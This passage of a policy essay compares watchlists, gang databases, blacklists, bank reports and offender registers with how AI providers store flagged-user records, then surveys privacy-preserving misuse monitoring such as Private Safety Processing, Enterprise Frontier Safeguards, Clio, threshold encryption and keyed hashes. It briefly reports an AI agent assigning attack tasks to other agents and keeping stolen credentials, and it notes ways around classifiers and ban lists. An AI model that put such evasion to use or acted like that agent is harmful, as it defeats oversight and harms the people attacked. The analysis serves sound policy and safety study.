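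Most of the results the government can show for the list are matches. In a 2007 audit, the Inspector General counted more than 99,000 calls to the Terrorist Screening Center from officials who thought they had found someone on the list. They had the right person in 53% of the calls and the wrong person in 43%, and the rest were inconclusive.

A correct match shows that the traveller is the person on the list, but not that the person is a terrorist. GAO's *Terrorist Watch List Screening* (2007) describes what happened after matches. Officials arrested some people and refused others entry, but most often they questioned people and released them, because they had too little evidence to do anything else. GAO still thought the encounters were useful, because investigators learned where suspects were going and with whom.

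Public evidence that the list has prevented an attack is hard to find. It helped to catch Faisal Shahzad, but only after his car bomb had failed to explode in Times Square in May 2010. Officials put him on the no-fly list two days later and took him off a flight to Dubai that evening. The Senate committee's staff note that no terrorist has brought down a US aircraft since the government expanded its screening after 2001, but stronger cockpit doors, better baggage scanners and bomb-makers' mistakes also help explain this. The government may have better evidence that it can't publish, but outsiders can't assess it.

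Two attacks show how hard it is to get the watchlist right. In 2011, officials entered Tamerlan Tsarnaev in a terrorism database but misspelt his surname. He travelled to Russia and back the next year, and in April 2013 he and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon. Omar Mateen was on the watchlist while the FBI investigated him, and was removed when the bureau closed the case in 2014. Two years later, he shot and killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando.

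Mateen's case is the best argument against removing people from a watchlist. If he had still been on the list when he bought his guns, the FBI would have received an alert, although it couldn't have blocked the sale on that basis alone. But agents had investigated him and found too little to charge him with. A rule that kept him on the list would also have kept everyone else the FBI had investigated and cleared, and an alert about one of them would have meant very little.

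### What carries over to an AI provider

A provider could easily repeat these record-keeping failures. A reviewer who overturns a flag has settled the matter for the user's account, much like an FBI agent who has closed a case, but somebody still has to remove the flag from the ban list, the classifier's training data and any contractor's copy. The auditors found that records stayed on the watchlist when nobody was responsible for removing them. They could discover this because they had a legal right to open the files, which no outsider has at an AI company.

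A provider would find it harder to repeat the successful review of the no-fly list. Anthropic banned about ten times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as there are people on the watchlist, too many for any staff to recheck by hand. Rechecking only the upheld flags for violence or weapons is more realistic, because there are far fewer of them.

AI providers should have less trouble with mistaken identity than border officers do. An officer has to work out whether a traveller named Mohammed Ahmed is the one on the list, whereas a provider's flag is attached to the account that triggered it. The main exceptions are shared and stolen accounts, and ban lists that match people by name.

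The bigger difference is that a provider holds the person's own words. It can show the novelist the questions about poison without exposing an informant, because the novelist wrote them. The provider may still want to hide exactly what triggered the classifier, so that others can't learn to evade it, but that is much less to keep secret. If the provider deletes the text and keeps only a score, it loses this advantage, and the novelist, like Latif, has to answer an accusation without being able to see it.

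A provider's usual sanction, a ban, is also much milder than being stranded abroad for years. That makes it easier to justify banning someone on weak evidence, but it doesn't justify keeping the evidence for years. However, a banned user has less legal protection. The constitutional right to a fair procedure, on which Latif relied, binds the government but not private companies, so in the United States a user mostly depends on whatever appeal the company offers.

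A company's referral can lead to a user it has flagged being put on the government's watchlist as well. Washington Examiner's *FBI put Catholic school teacher on terrorist watch list after unverified tip* (2026) reports allegations by Senate Republicans about the FBI's treatment of Christine Crowder, a teacher married to a federal air marshal. They allege that, after an anonymous tip connected with the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, the FBI put her on a watchlist and kept her under surveillance for more than two years. Republicans were investigating a Democratic administration, so the findings deserve some caution. A referral from an AI provider is also a tip, and it comes with a name and a transcript. If the FBI opened even a preliminary terrorism investigation in response, it could nominate the user for the watchlist. Even if the provider later decided that its reviewers had misread the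 conversation and restored the account, the user would stay on the watchlist until an agent filed the paperwork to remove the entry.

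## What do gang databases, blacklists and offender registers show?

The terrorist watchlist alone isn't enough to tell which of its faults come from listing suspects at all and which come from the way one government ran it. Other lists help to separate the two, because they had different rules about who went on them and who could read them. There are also decent studies of whether one of these lists, the American sex offender register, prevents crime, but none for the watchlist.

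### CalGang

CalGang is a database that California's police forces share to record suspected gang members. It is meant to be an index to arrest reports and field notes kept elsewhere. In November 2015 it listed more than 150,000 people, who had been in it for an average of five and a half years.

To enter someone in CalGang as a gang member, an officer generally had to find that the person met two of ten criteria. Some criteria, such as admitting to membership, were strong evidence, but others were much weaker. According to the California State Auditor's *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (2016), officers cited association with known members in 44% of first entries, being seen in gang areas in 30% and gang clothing in 25%. A teenager who lived in a gang area and spent time with a cousin listed as a member could meet two criteria without planning any crime.

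The auditors checked the listings of 100 people, 25 from each of four police and sheriff's departments. The departments lacked adequate support for listing 13 of the people, and for 131 of the 563 criteria recorded against the whole group. In Sonoma County, officers had listed a man for admitting gang membership when he was booked into jail, and for an arrest "consistent with gang activity". The jail's file showed that he had denied membership, and he had been arrested for resisting arrest. Officers are supposed to establish that a gang exists before they list its members, but the departments could show they had done this for only one of the nine gangs the auditors examined.

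A search of the whole database found 42 people listed as under one year old when they were entered, 28 of them for "admitting to being gang members". Someone most likely typed the wrong birth dates. But nobody had noticed these impossible records in a police intelligence system, so less obvious mistakes had little chance of being caught. The same search found more than 600 people whose deletion dates were beyond the five-year limit, including more than 250 whose dates were over a century away.

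Nobody outside the police checked CalGang's records. The departments that used the database elected its governing board, and their own audits covered less than 1% of the records. One Sonoma sergeant entered about 95% of his department's records and was also responsible for auditing them. At three of the departments, a total of 65 former employees still had working accounts.

The auditors found that a CalGang listing could matter to the people listed, although police officials had told them it made little difference because officers had to rely on the underlying documents. Three agencies admitted using CalGang for employment or military screening, which its rules prohibited, and it was cited in at least four appeal cases as support for expert opinions about gang membership. Since 2014, state law had required police to tell children and their parents before listing a child, but two departments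 failed to give proper notice in more than 70% of the 129 cases the auditors reviewed.

California responded with a 2017 law that put the state's Department of Justice in charge, and with detailed regulations in 2020. In between, the Los Angeles police found that their own officers had entered false information, and they left the system. The force had supplied nearly a quarter of about 78,000 records, and the state cut off access to all the records it had supplied, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Becerra Restricts Access to LAPD-Generated CalGang Records* (2020). The 2016 auditors had looked for missing evidence, a check that doesn't reliably catch an officer who invents it.

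Under the current rules, police can't disclose CalGang records for decisions about a person's job, housing or education, or for enforcing federal immigration law, unless another law requires it. They can't list anyone under 13. They must notify the people they add, who may contest the entry in writing, according to the California Policy Lab's *Trends in California’s Application of Gang Enhancements*. Adults' records expire after five years and children's after three, unless new evidence restarts that period.

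Automatic deletion has removed far more records than the complaints procedure. In the year to September 2024, police granted four of 25 requests for removal, while 7,137 records expired, the California Department of Justice reported. By September 2025 the database held 9,948 records, less than a tenth of its 2015 size, partly because Los Angeles and other forces had withdrawn. Expiry also helps people who can't benefit from a right to complain because they never learn of their entry or are unwilling to argue with the police about it.

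The 2024 audits also suggest that the state now checks records properly, since only 15 of the 750 individual records it examined failed. Gangs failed much more often, in 154 of the 615 audits completed by then. When a gang fails, its members must also be removed from the database, however well documented their membership is. An AI provider has a similar problem if it narrows its definition of a dangerous topic. A flag correctly applied under the old definition may then no longer have a basis, and checking the user's file won't reveal that.

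Nobody seems to have established how useful CalGang was at any size. The state's annual reports give the number of entries, deletions and audits, but they include no estimate of how many crimes the database helped to solve.

### London's Gangs Matrix

London's Metropolitan Police built the Gangs Matrix after the 2011 riots. On paper, its entry standard was stricter than CalGang's, because reliable intelligence from more than one source had to corroborate that a person was a gang member. The police then scored each person for violence and graded them red, amber or green. At its peak in 2017, the list held about 3,800 people.

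Many people on London's Gangs Matrix posed little apparent danger, and some were listed because they were at risk of becoming victims. The Mayor of London's *Mayor publishes Gangs Matrix review* (2018) reported that 38% had a harm score of zero, that 80% were black, and that people stayed on the list for more than two years on average.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, served an enforcement notice on the police in November 2018. It accepted that the database had a valid purpose. But according to Local Government Lawyer, it found that the Matrix did not clearly distinguish victims from perpetrators, which confused its users, and that the police shared it with outside bodies without separating high-risk people from low-risk ones. Some boroughs also kept informal lists of people they had removed from the Matrix, so officers kept monitoring them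 after intelligence had shown they were no longer active.

The existence of those informal lists is the most useful finding for anyone designing a deletion policy. Removing a name from the official database changed little for a person whose borough still had it in a spreadsheet. A reviewer at an AI company who remembers a troubling user might also keep an unofficial record, for conscientious reasons.

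The most serious documented consequence of the sharing occurred in Newham, in east London. On 26 January 2017 a council employee emailed redacted and unredacted versions of the Matrix to 44 recipients, including an outside voluntary agency. The unredacted version listed the birth dates, home addresses and alleged gangs of 203 people. Between May and September, rival gang members obtained photographs of it through Snapchat.

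Serious gang violence followed in Newham that year, and some of the victims were on the list. The Information Commissioner's Office's *London council fined by the ICO for disclosing sensitive personal data* explains that it isn't possible to say whether the leak caused any of the attacks. Gang members were already at high risk of violence, so some of those 203 people would probably have been attacked anyway. The council could have avoided the risk by sending the redacted copy it already had. It did not report the breach to the regulator and didn't open its own investigation until December. The ICO fined it £145,000.

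The Metropolitan Police also had evidence in favour of the Matrix, which they concluded "saves lives". An analysis of 7,000 people who had been on it found that their recorded offending rose before they were listed, fell sharply once they were listed, and kept falling more gradually after they came off. They were also victims of crime less often.

That doesn't justify the conclusion, though it is better evidence than exists for most such lists. Police tend to list people when their offending is at its worst, and it usually falls afterwards whether or not anyone intervenes. Young men also commit fewer crimes as they get older. And about a third of the people on the Matrix in 2017 were in custody, where they had less opportunity to commit street violence. To separate the list's effect from these other causes, the police would have needed to compare the people on it with similar young men who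 weren't. Neither their account nor the Mayor's announcement describes such a comparison.

The reforms made the list smaller but did not much change its makeup. By December 2021 it had fallen to 1,933 people, of whom 65% were still graded green and 80% were still black, according to the *Review of the Metropolitan Police Service Gangs Violence Matrix* (2022) by MOPAC, the Mayor's policing office. In its modelling, a person's record of offending was the strongest predictor of being listed. Ethnicity was a weaker but still significant predictor, so differences in offending did not fully explain who was on the list.

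In November 2022, days before a court was due to hear a challenge to the Gangs Matrix, the police removed more than 1,100 people from it and promised a complete redesign (Computer Weekly's *Met police removes nearly two thirds of people from Gangs Matrix*). Liberty, the human rights group that brought the case, says the police conceded that the Matrix was unlawful (*Harms of Gangs Matrix set to be repeated, groups warn* (2024)); the police refer to a legal agreement. The police stopped using the Matrix on 13 February 2024.

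The police planned to destroy the data a year later, and until then to keep it only to answer requests from people who wanted to know what was recorded about them. A minister told Parliament that no policing purpose justified keeping it longer, according to Parallel Parliament's *Gangs*. The delay was sensible because people who had lost a flat or a job because of the database might never have been able to prove they were listed if the police had wiped it on the day it closed.

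The Metropolitan Police now use the Violence Harm Assessment, which scores people mainly on crime reports. Each report's score falls by a third every 12 months. If each cut applies to the remaining score, a report counts for about 30% of its original weight after three years. The police say they don't share the list outside the force, but in most cases they won't tell people they are on it. Ffrench, who founded a group that took the police to court over the Matrix, and Whitfield acknowledge that the new tool is more systematic and time-limited. They still call it discriminatory because 67% of the people on it are black.

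### The Consulting Association

The closest match to a list run by AI companies is the card index kept by the Consulting Association, which sold information about building workers to construction companies deciding whom to hire. In February 2009 the ICO raided the offices of Ian Kerr, a private investigator in Droitwich who ran the association, and found files on 3,213 workers.

More than 40 companies had subscribed, paying £3,000 a year and about £2.20 for each person they looked up. The cards covered union activity, politics and personal relationships, with comments such as "ex-shop steward, definite problems" and "Irish ex-Army, bad egg", according to Hunton's *ICO dawn raid uncovers covert database of construction workers*. There was no useful entry standard. Dave Smith, who had been fired several times after raising concerns about site safety, found that he had been listed because of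 his safety complaints (Hazards' *All fired up* (2009)).

Building reported that subscribers could also add information. A site manager who had fallen out with a worker could therefore write the entry that the next employer would read, and that employer had no way to tell whether it was written out of spite. The companies collectively owned the association under its constitution, according to Hazards' *Britain* (2009), so the people in charge of the list had no interest in protecting anyone on it.

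The companies used Kerr's blacklist heavily, paying him £478,937 between April 2006 and February 2009, according to Building's *Information Commissioner to serve Enforcement Notices*. Even if 40 companies had each paid three annual subscriptions in that time, nearly £119,000 would be left over, enough for about 54,000 searches at £2.20 each.

Workers weren't told they were on the blacklist. The Information Commissioner's Office's *Construction employment deny list* quotes Steve Acheson, an electrician from near Manchester, on the experience: "You’ve got a job, then you haven’t got a job." A worker can blame one rejection on bad luck. A blacklist starts to look like the likelier explanation only after many rejections, and by then the worker may have left the trade.

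The law did little to punish those responsible. A court fined Kerr £5,000, which the unions called "totally inadequate" (Safety and Health Practitioner's *Operator of blacklisting database fined GBP 5000* (2009)). The ICO served enforcement notices on 14 companies, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *PL&B UK E-news, Issue 93*. In a later report, the union GMB complained that the ICO had told only 224 of the people on the list that they were on it, according to Building's *Details emerge of contractors’ use of illegal blacklist up until 2009*. Britain banned blacklists of trade unionists in 2010, and in 2016 several of the largest contractors settled claims by hundreds of workers.

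A shared ban list for chatbots would differ from Kerr's cards in important ways. Most of the workers on the cards had done something lawful and often useful, while some flagged users have asked for help with a killing. An AI company's motive would probably be safety, and losing access to a chatbot isn't the same as losing a trade. But the structure would be much the same. Competitors would contribute entries, consult them in private and jointly control the rules, and none of them would have a commercial reason to remove a name.

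### Bank reports and the "crying wolf" problem

Banks have reported their customers to governments for decades, and their experience shows what can happen when the law makes companies responsible for spotting criminals. An American bank must file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves crime. The bank must not tell the customer about the report. Investigators from many agencies can search these reports, and customers have no procedure for contesting them.

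Almost all the penalties fall on banks that report too little. In 2024 TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion after failing to properly monitor and report suspicious transactions. A bank that files a needless report faces no comparable penalty, because federal law protects it from lawsuits by the customer.

The economist Előd Takáts modelled the result in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In his model, the bank knows more than the government about how suspicious a transaction is. It chooses how closely to monitor its customers and which transactions to report, and it pays a fine if it fails to report one that turns out to be money laundering. The government uses the reports to decide what to investigate. With no fine, the bank has little reason to report anything. As the fine rises, the bank reports more, which at first helps the government. Past a certain point, the bank starts reporting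 transactions that it considers almost certainly innocent, to avoid the fine. If it reports every transaction, the government learns no more about which ones to investigate than if the bank had reported none.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each report costs the bank $50 to file, so the bank files whenever the chance of laundering multiplied by the expected fine for missing it exceeds $50. It has 100 transactions with a 50% chance of being laundering, 1,000 with a 5% chance and 100,000 with a 0.1% chance. Investigators have time for 100 reports and can't tell which ones the bank found most suspicious.

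| Expected fine for a missed case | Reports filed | Launderers reported | Launderers found in 100 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| $2,000 | 1,100 | 100 | About 9 |
| $100,000 | 101,100 | 200 | Fewer than 1 |

The highest fine quadruples the number of launderers in the government's files, and the government catches almost none of them.

Takáts argued that American data fitted his model, since fines and reports had both risen while prosecutions for money laundering had fallen. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because prosecutors also had other priorities after September 2001. American banks and similar institutions filed about 163,000 reports in 2000. FinCEN received about 4.7 million in the 2024 financial year, though that total includes other kinds of business as well. Britain's National Crime Agency received more than 870,000 in the year to March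 2024.

It is disputed how many of these reports anyone acts on. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions in 2018 and found that law enforcement had followed up about 4% of their reports. But the banks would like to file fewer, and a report can be useful without a follow-up call. An investigator may search the database years later and find the one report that links two suspects. Real reports also describe what worried the bank, so investigators can sort them better than they could sort my invented ones. This is the best answer to Takáts, but it is also an argument for a very large, permanent and searchable store of reports on people, most of whom are innocent. The reports are supposed to be secret, but in 2020 journalists published stories based on more than 2,100 leaked ones.

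Takáts proposed lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report. The fee would give a bank a reason to look closely at a transaction before reporting it. Governments have shown little interest in this, perhaps because ministers fear being blamed if a bank is discouraged from reporting a terrorist. American regulators took a smaller step in October 2025, when they told banks that they needn't document every decision not to file a report.

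AI providers are starting to face similar incentives. Dozens of plaintiffs are suing OpenAI over one referral it didn't make, while a provider that makes a needless referral in good faith has much less to fear. OpenAI's 200 or so referrals in a quarter are far too few to overwhelm the police of several countries. A law that punished missed referrals but not careless ones could change that within a year or two, because the companies already have millions of flags they could refer. The police would then receive the novelist's questions about poison along with a message like the one OpenAI's reviewers saw in June 2025, and might spend the same few minutes on each.

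### Sex offender registers

Sex offender registers have the strictest entry standard of these lists, because people are normally added only after a court convicts them. Registration laws require offenders to give the police their address and other details. Notification laws also let the public see some of that information, usually on a website. Congress pushed states to adopt registration in 1994 and notification in 1996, but states did so at different times and in different ways, so researchers could try to separate the effects of the two policies.

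*Do Sex Offender Registration and Notification Laws Affect Criminal Behavior?* (2011), by J. J. Prescott and Jonah Rockoff, used more than a decade of police data from 15 states to compare changes in reported sex offences where a law had taken effect with changes where it hadn't. The data included each victim's relationship to the offender. This mattered because police who know which offenders live nearby should find it easier to solve crimes against those offenders' neighbours and acquaintances than crimes against strangers.

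Registration seemed to reduce reported sex offences. A register of average size was associated with about 13% fewer of them, and the fall was concentrated in offences against people who knew the offender, as the explanation predicts. There was little sign of a fall in attacks on strangers.

Prescott and Rockoff found that notification laws were associated with fewer offences when registers were small, but the benefit shrank as the registers grew. This is the opposite of what we would expect if notification worked by warning people about the offenders near them. They interpret this to mean that the threat of public exposure deters people who have never been caught, but that exposure makes those already on the register more likely to offend again, because someone who has lost their home, job and friends has less to lose by going back to prison.

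This interpretation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers inferred reoffending from the size of the registers and didn't follow individual offenders. They could also count only reported crimes, and notification may change how willing people are to report a relative whose name would appear on a public website.

*The effectiveness of Sex Offender Registration and Notification* (2021), a meta-analysis by Kristen Zgoba and Meghan Mitchell, combined 18 studies that followed about 475,000 individuals released from prison. It found that registration and notification had no statistically significant effect on reoffending.

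The meta-analysis doesn't necessarily contradict the favorable finding on registration, because most of its studies measured registration and notification together. If registration reduces reoffending and notification increases it, the combined effect could be close to zero. Studies of released prisoners also couldn't detect any effect on people who had never been convicted. But it is possible that registration does nothing, and that Prescott and Rockoff picked up some other difference between states. I would put more weight on their warning about notification than on the 13%, since the meta-analysis doesn't support the main reason for publishing names, which is to make convicted offenders less dangerous.

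### Why the readers matter so much

In Prescott and Rockoff's study, offender registers appeared to reduce crime when only the police could read them, but making them public appeared to undo some of that benefit. Britain has no public website. Offenders there register with the police, and a parent who is worried about a particular person can ask the police for information.

The number of people who can read a list matters less than what they can do to someone because of what they read. The Matrix entries that reached Snapchat were no less accurate than they had been on a police computer, but rival gangs could now use them to find people's homes. Kerr's list had only about 40 customers, far fewer readers than CalGang, but it may have done more damage to the average person on it because those customers controlled so many of the jobs in the trade. If only an AI company's safety team can see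 a flag, the novelist may lose an account. The novelist could lose a job if an employer saw it, or have the house searched if the police did.

Restricting who can read a list doesn't make its entries correct, though. Few outsiders can read bank reports, and most of the reports are still about innocent people. A restriction can also hide errors, because the person listed is often best placed to spot them. If anyone had shown the man in Sonoma his entry, he could have told the auditors years earlier about his jail interview. The people on both of London's lists and on Kerr's couldn't see most of the information about them either.

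| Failure | Lists that show it | A list that avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| Loose entry | CalGang accepted clothing and location as criteria; the Consulting Association accepted a manager's opinion; banks report bare suspicion | Sex offender registers normally require a conviction |
| No expiry | CalGang had deletion dates a century away; London boroughs kept lists of people removed from the Matrix; Kerr's files went back more than 15 years | CalGang now deletes records after three or five years |
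| Wide copying | Newham emailed the Matrix to 44 recipients; Kerr sold entries to more than 40 companies; American states publish offenders' names | London's Violence Harm Assessment stays inside the police |
| No notice | Kerr's workers never knew; banks must not tell customers; police often failed to notify children listed on CalGang | CalGang's current rules require notice |
| No measure of benefit | CalGang's annual reports don't estimate crimes solved; the Matrix had no published comparison group; the value of most bank reports is unknown | Researchers have tested sex offender registers, with mixed results |

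## Can misuse be detected without a store of readable records?

Limiting who can read a list helps somewhat, but thieves and courts can still get whatever the provider can read. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to detect misuse while the provider holds less readable text, or none. Large business customers can now get some of these protections, but people with ordinary chatbot accounts mostly can't.

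Every design has to keep some information. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), points out that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains something from one moment to the next. A provider can still choose what to keep, where to store it and who can unlock it.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing for business customers with zero data retention. OpenAI's existing checks for those customers cover each request separately, so they can miss an attack spread over several conversations.

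Under the new system, prompts and replies stay on servers that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing a version that stores them on its own servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have. In both versions, software reads related conversations together and looks for patterns. When it finds one, the customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity. OpenAI's staff still can't open the conversations, except to view images that may show child sexual abuse.

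If police demanded the alerts, OpenAI could hand over the category, the severity and the customer's name. That is still a flagged record, and "biological weapons, high severity" beside a small laboratory's name could do a lot of damage. Police would have to get the text itself from the customer. That may be easier than getting it from OpenAI, because prosecutors can often obtain a company's own files with a subpoena, while OpenAI insists on a warrant for content.

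OpenAI planned to start rolling out Private Safety Processing and publish a technical white paper in September. Public searches had found neither by early December. Microsoft and Databricks were among the early testers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, which cites Bloomberg. The Next Web points out that until the paper appears, outsiders can't check the central claim that the system follows patterns across conversations that nobody at OpenAI reads.

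### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic is further along with its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the company opened it to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. The customer stores prompts and replies in its own Amazon or Google cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Support for Microsoft's cloud is due later.

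Anthropic's software checks a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen a customer's credentials. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an example of what the software is meant to catch, an operation against about 50 organisations that Anthropic documented in September. An AI agent in that operation assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

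A suspicious pattern produces a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or replies. The customer's security team retrieves it, reads the flagged conversations in its own storage and reports back to Anthropic. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy of the text once it has reached the customer's storage, and that neither company's staff can review it. Customers can choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review.

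Customers outside the programme remain under the 30-day rule, though Anthropic has given eligible ones temporary zero retention, which it can withdraw. For customers who reach Claude Fable 5 or 5.1 through Amazon, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, in the edition for its European cloud, ends zero retention on 31 December 2026. After that, AWS will keep all their traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what the classifiers flag. AWS doesn't share the text with Anthropic, so a third company would hold the readable store. AWS's terms predate the public beta, and the date may change.

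Keeping the text with customers would make thefts smaller and more frequent, but would change the average loss less. Suppose 1,000 customers each hold one-thousandth of the records, and each store has the 2% yearly risk of theft from the earlier example. Thieves would then empty about 20 small stores a year, while a central store would lose everything once every 50 years on average. No single theft from a customer would be a catastrophe, but a small firm may protect its store less well than Anthropic would.

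It is also unclear whether someone suing Anthropic could obtain logs held in a customer's account. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company has addressed the question. US courts can order a party to produce documents under its control, and a plaintiff could argue that Anthropic has some control over logs its software has permission to read. When the court in the New York Times case made OpenAI preserve deleted chats, OpenAI said its zero-retention customers were unaffected because it had never held their data. A customer using Enterprise Frontier Safeguards does have stored logs, and a court could put a legal hold on them.

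### Clio and grouped summaries

For some purposes, a provider doesn't need to know who wrote what. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system that shows analysts what large numbers of people use Claude for without showing them the conversations.

In Clio, a language model first reads each conversation in a sample and writes a short summary that leaves out identifying details. A second program groups similar summaries, and a model then gives each group a title and description. Clio discards groups that cover too few accounts and checks for any remaining private details. When Anthropic tested Clio on about 19,000 artificial conversations whose topics it already knew, the system reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

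Clio found a network of accounts using Claude to write spam for search engines. Their conversations broke the rules only when taken together. Clio also showed that Anthropic's classifiers had wrongly flagged job seekers' CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players' combat statistics. An analyst could use the same method to discover, without reading any manuscripts, that a classifier keeps flagging murder mysteries.

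Grouping is much worse at finding a lone attacker, because the minimum group size that protects the novelist also hides anyone whose plan is unlike everyone else's. Anthropic also had to trace the spam group back to particular accounts to ban them, so it still needed records linking conversations to users, which police could obtain with a warrant regardless of what the analysts see.

### Confidential computing

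A customer of either company has to trust that the monitoring software reports only what the company says it reports. Confidential computing could replace some of that trust with a technical check.

The processor encrypts the memory a program is using, so that even the machine's administrator sees only scrambled data. Before a user's device sends a prompt, it checks the program through a process called remote attestation. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key built into the chip, and the device compares that fingerprint with one the provider has published. If the two match, the device encrypts the prompt so that only that program can read it. A monitoring program protected in this way could read a month of conversations and release only a category and a severity, so the provider would have nothing else to give a court.

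In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that such techniques can give stronger and more auditable guarantees than a written policy, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the difficulties. Tetali leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, which builds privacy infrastructure. OpenAI hasn't published enough about Private Safety Processing to show whether it uses these techniques.

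Updates are awkward because any change to the program changes its fingerprint, and someone has to inspect the new version before users have reason to trust it. Providers revise their classifiers often and don't want to publish them because doing so would help people evade detection. A provider could publish only the code that limits what leaves the protected memory, and load the classifier as private data. But it could then load a classifier that flags union organisers without changing the attestation.

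The hardware can be breached too. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD processors. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a provider has if it runs its own data centre. A service can also be labelled confidential and still leave requests exposed. The intruder at NEAR AI could have watched requests sent in confidential mode.

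### Threshold encryption

A provider could also encrypt each flagged conversation and split the key into shares, so that nobody can read the conversation until the same user has been flagged several times.

Suppose the threshold is two, and the user's device picks the number 12 as its secret key. The device draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 12, with a random slope of 5. It encrypts flagged conversations with the key and attaches one point on the line to each, (1, 17) to the first and (2, 22) to the second. With one point, the provider learns nothing about the key, because lines through (1, 17) cross the axis at every possible height. Two points determine the line, so the provider can find the key and decrypt both conversations. For a threshold of *t*, the device uses a polynomial of degree *t* − 1, which takes *t* points to determine. Real systems use enormous numbers so that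 nobody can guess the key.

Apple announced a system of this kind in August 2021 to find child sexual abuse material in photos uploaded to iCloud. The phone would compare a fingerprint of each photo with those of known abuse images, and the result would be hidden from the phone. It would then upload an encrypted packet containing one share. Apple could open the packets only after about 30 matches. It estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion per year.

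Within weeks, researchers had extracted Apple's fingerprinting software from its devices and produced unrelated images with the same fingerprint. Privacy groups objected that governments could demand that the list of known images include other pictures, such as political ones. Apple postponed the system that September and abandoned it in December 2022.

The design works less well for chatbots because there is no list of known dangerous questions to match against. A classifier has to read the text instead, and if it runs on the provider's ordinary servers, the threshold protects only the stored copy.

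Unlocking a user's text only after three flags could still spare many people. In the earlier example, someone who sends 1,000 queries a year had a 39% chance of at least one false flag. The chance of three or more is only about 1.4%, so nearly all such users' text would stay locked. The threshold would not help a toxicologist if the classifier flags 1% of their queries, because they would almost certainly reach three flags within the year.

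The drawback of the threshold is delay. A single message about a new gun and a target would stay locked until two more flags arrived. A provider could exempt the most severe flags from the threshold, but that would also immediately expose people who write something terrible in distress and don't mean it.

### Recognising a banned user without keeping the text

A ban list doesn't need conversations or readable phone and card numbers. A hash function turns an identifier into a fixed string of characters that nobody can convert directly back. Hashing alone protects phone numbers badly, because there are at most 10 billion ten-digit numbers, and a single graphics card can hash all of them in seconds and compare the results with the list. A keyed hash also mixes in a long secret key, so a thief without the key can't run that search.

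Suppose a provider bans someone for planning violence. The account used the phone number 202-555-0147. The provider computes a keyed hash of the number, which might begin 7c1e, and stores it with the word "violence" and an expiry date. It then deletes the number and the conversations. Six months later the same person signs up with a different name and email address but the same phone number. The system computes the same hash, finds it on the list and either blocks the account or sends it to a reviewer. The reviewer learns only that the provider once banned someone with this number for violence.

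A thief who takes both the list and the key can hash every possible number and recover the whole list in seconds. The provider can reduce that risk by keeping the key in a separate hardware device that computes hashes but never releases the key. If the device handles 100 requests a second, hashing 10 billion numbers would take about three years. An intruder who could use the device could still check whether a particular politician or former spouse was on the list, and a court could order the provider to run the same check.

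A banned user can evade a list of hashed phone numbers by buying a new SIM card. Changing one digit of a number changes the whole hash, so the list can't show that two identifiers are similar, which an investigator with readable records might notice. Also storing hashes of the user's payment card and device makes evasion harder. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a keyed hash would have caught the second account only if that account shared an exact identifier with the first, and OpenAI hasn't said whether it did.

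Phone companies reassign abandoned numbers, so a stranger could inherit a banned user's number and be wrongly refused an account. Without stored text, the provider can't compare the stranger's writing with the banned user's. It could instead accept proof of when the stranger got the number, and the record's expiry date limits how long the problem lasts.

### Deletion by destroying the key

Companies find it hard to delete every copy of a record, because copies sit in backups and sometimes with contractors. If the provider encrypts each flagged record with a separate key before copying it anywhere, it can make every copy unreadable by deleting that key. A key is only 32 bytes, so the provider can keep it in one closely guarded place.

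Deleting a record by destroying its encryption key works only if each record has its own key. If one key covers all of a company's chats, the provider can't remove one employee's overturned flag without erasing everything else. The provider also has to be sure that no backup of the key exists. Destroying the key doesn't remove text that someone has already decrypted, such as a sample in a classifier's training data or a reviewer's screenshot.

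Customers who hold their own encryption key can partly check how a provider uses it. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* explains that eligible organisations can keep a key in their own cloud account, where the audit logs record every operation Anthropic performs with it. An individual whose provider holds the key has to trust the company's word that it has been destroyed. A provider also cannot destroy a key while a legal hold covers the record, because that would destroy evidence.

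| Design | Who holds the text | Who holds the key | What the provider learns | What a court could get from the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private Safety Processing | Customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | Customer | Category and severity | Alerts and account details |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Customer | Customer | What the customer reports back | Those reports; access to the customer's logs is untested |
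| Clio | Provider | Provider | Descriptions of groups | Any conversations still stored |
| Confidential computing | Provider, in encrypted form | The protected program | What the program releases | The same output |
| Threshold encryption | Provider, in encrypted form | Nobody, until enough flags accumulate | The number of flags, then the text | The text of users past the threshold |
| Keyed hashes | Nobody | Provider | Whether a new account matches a banned one | Whether a given identifier is on the list |
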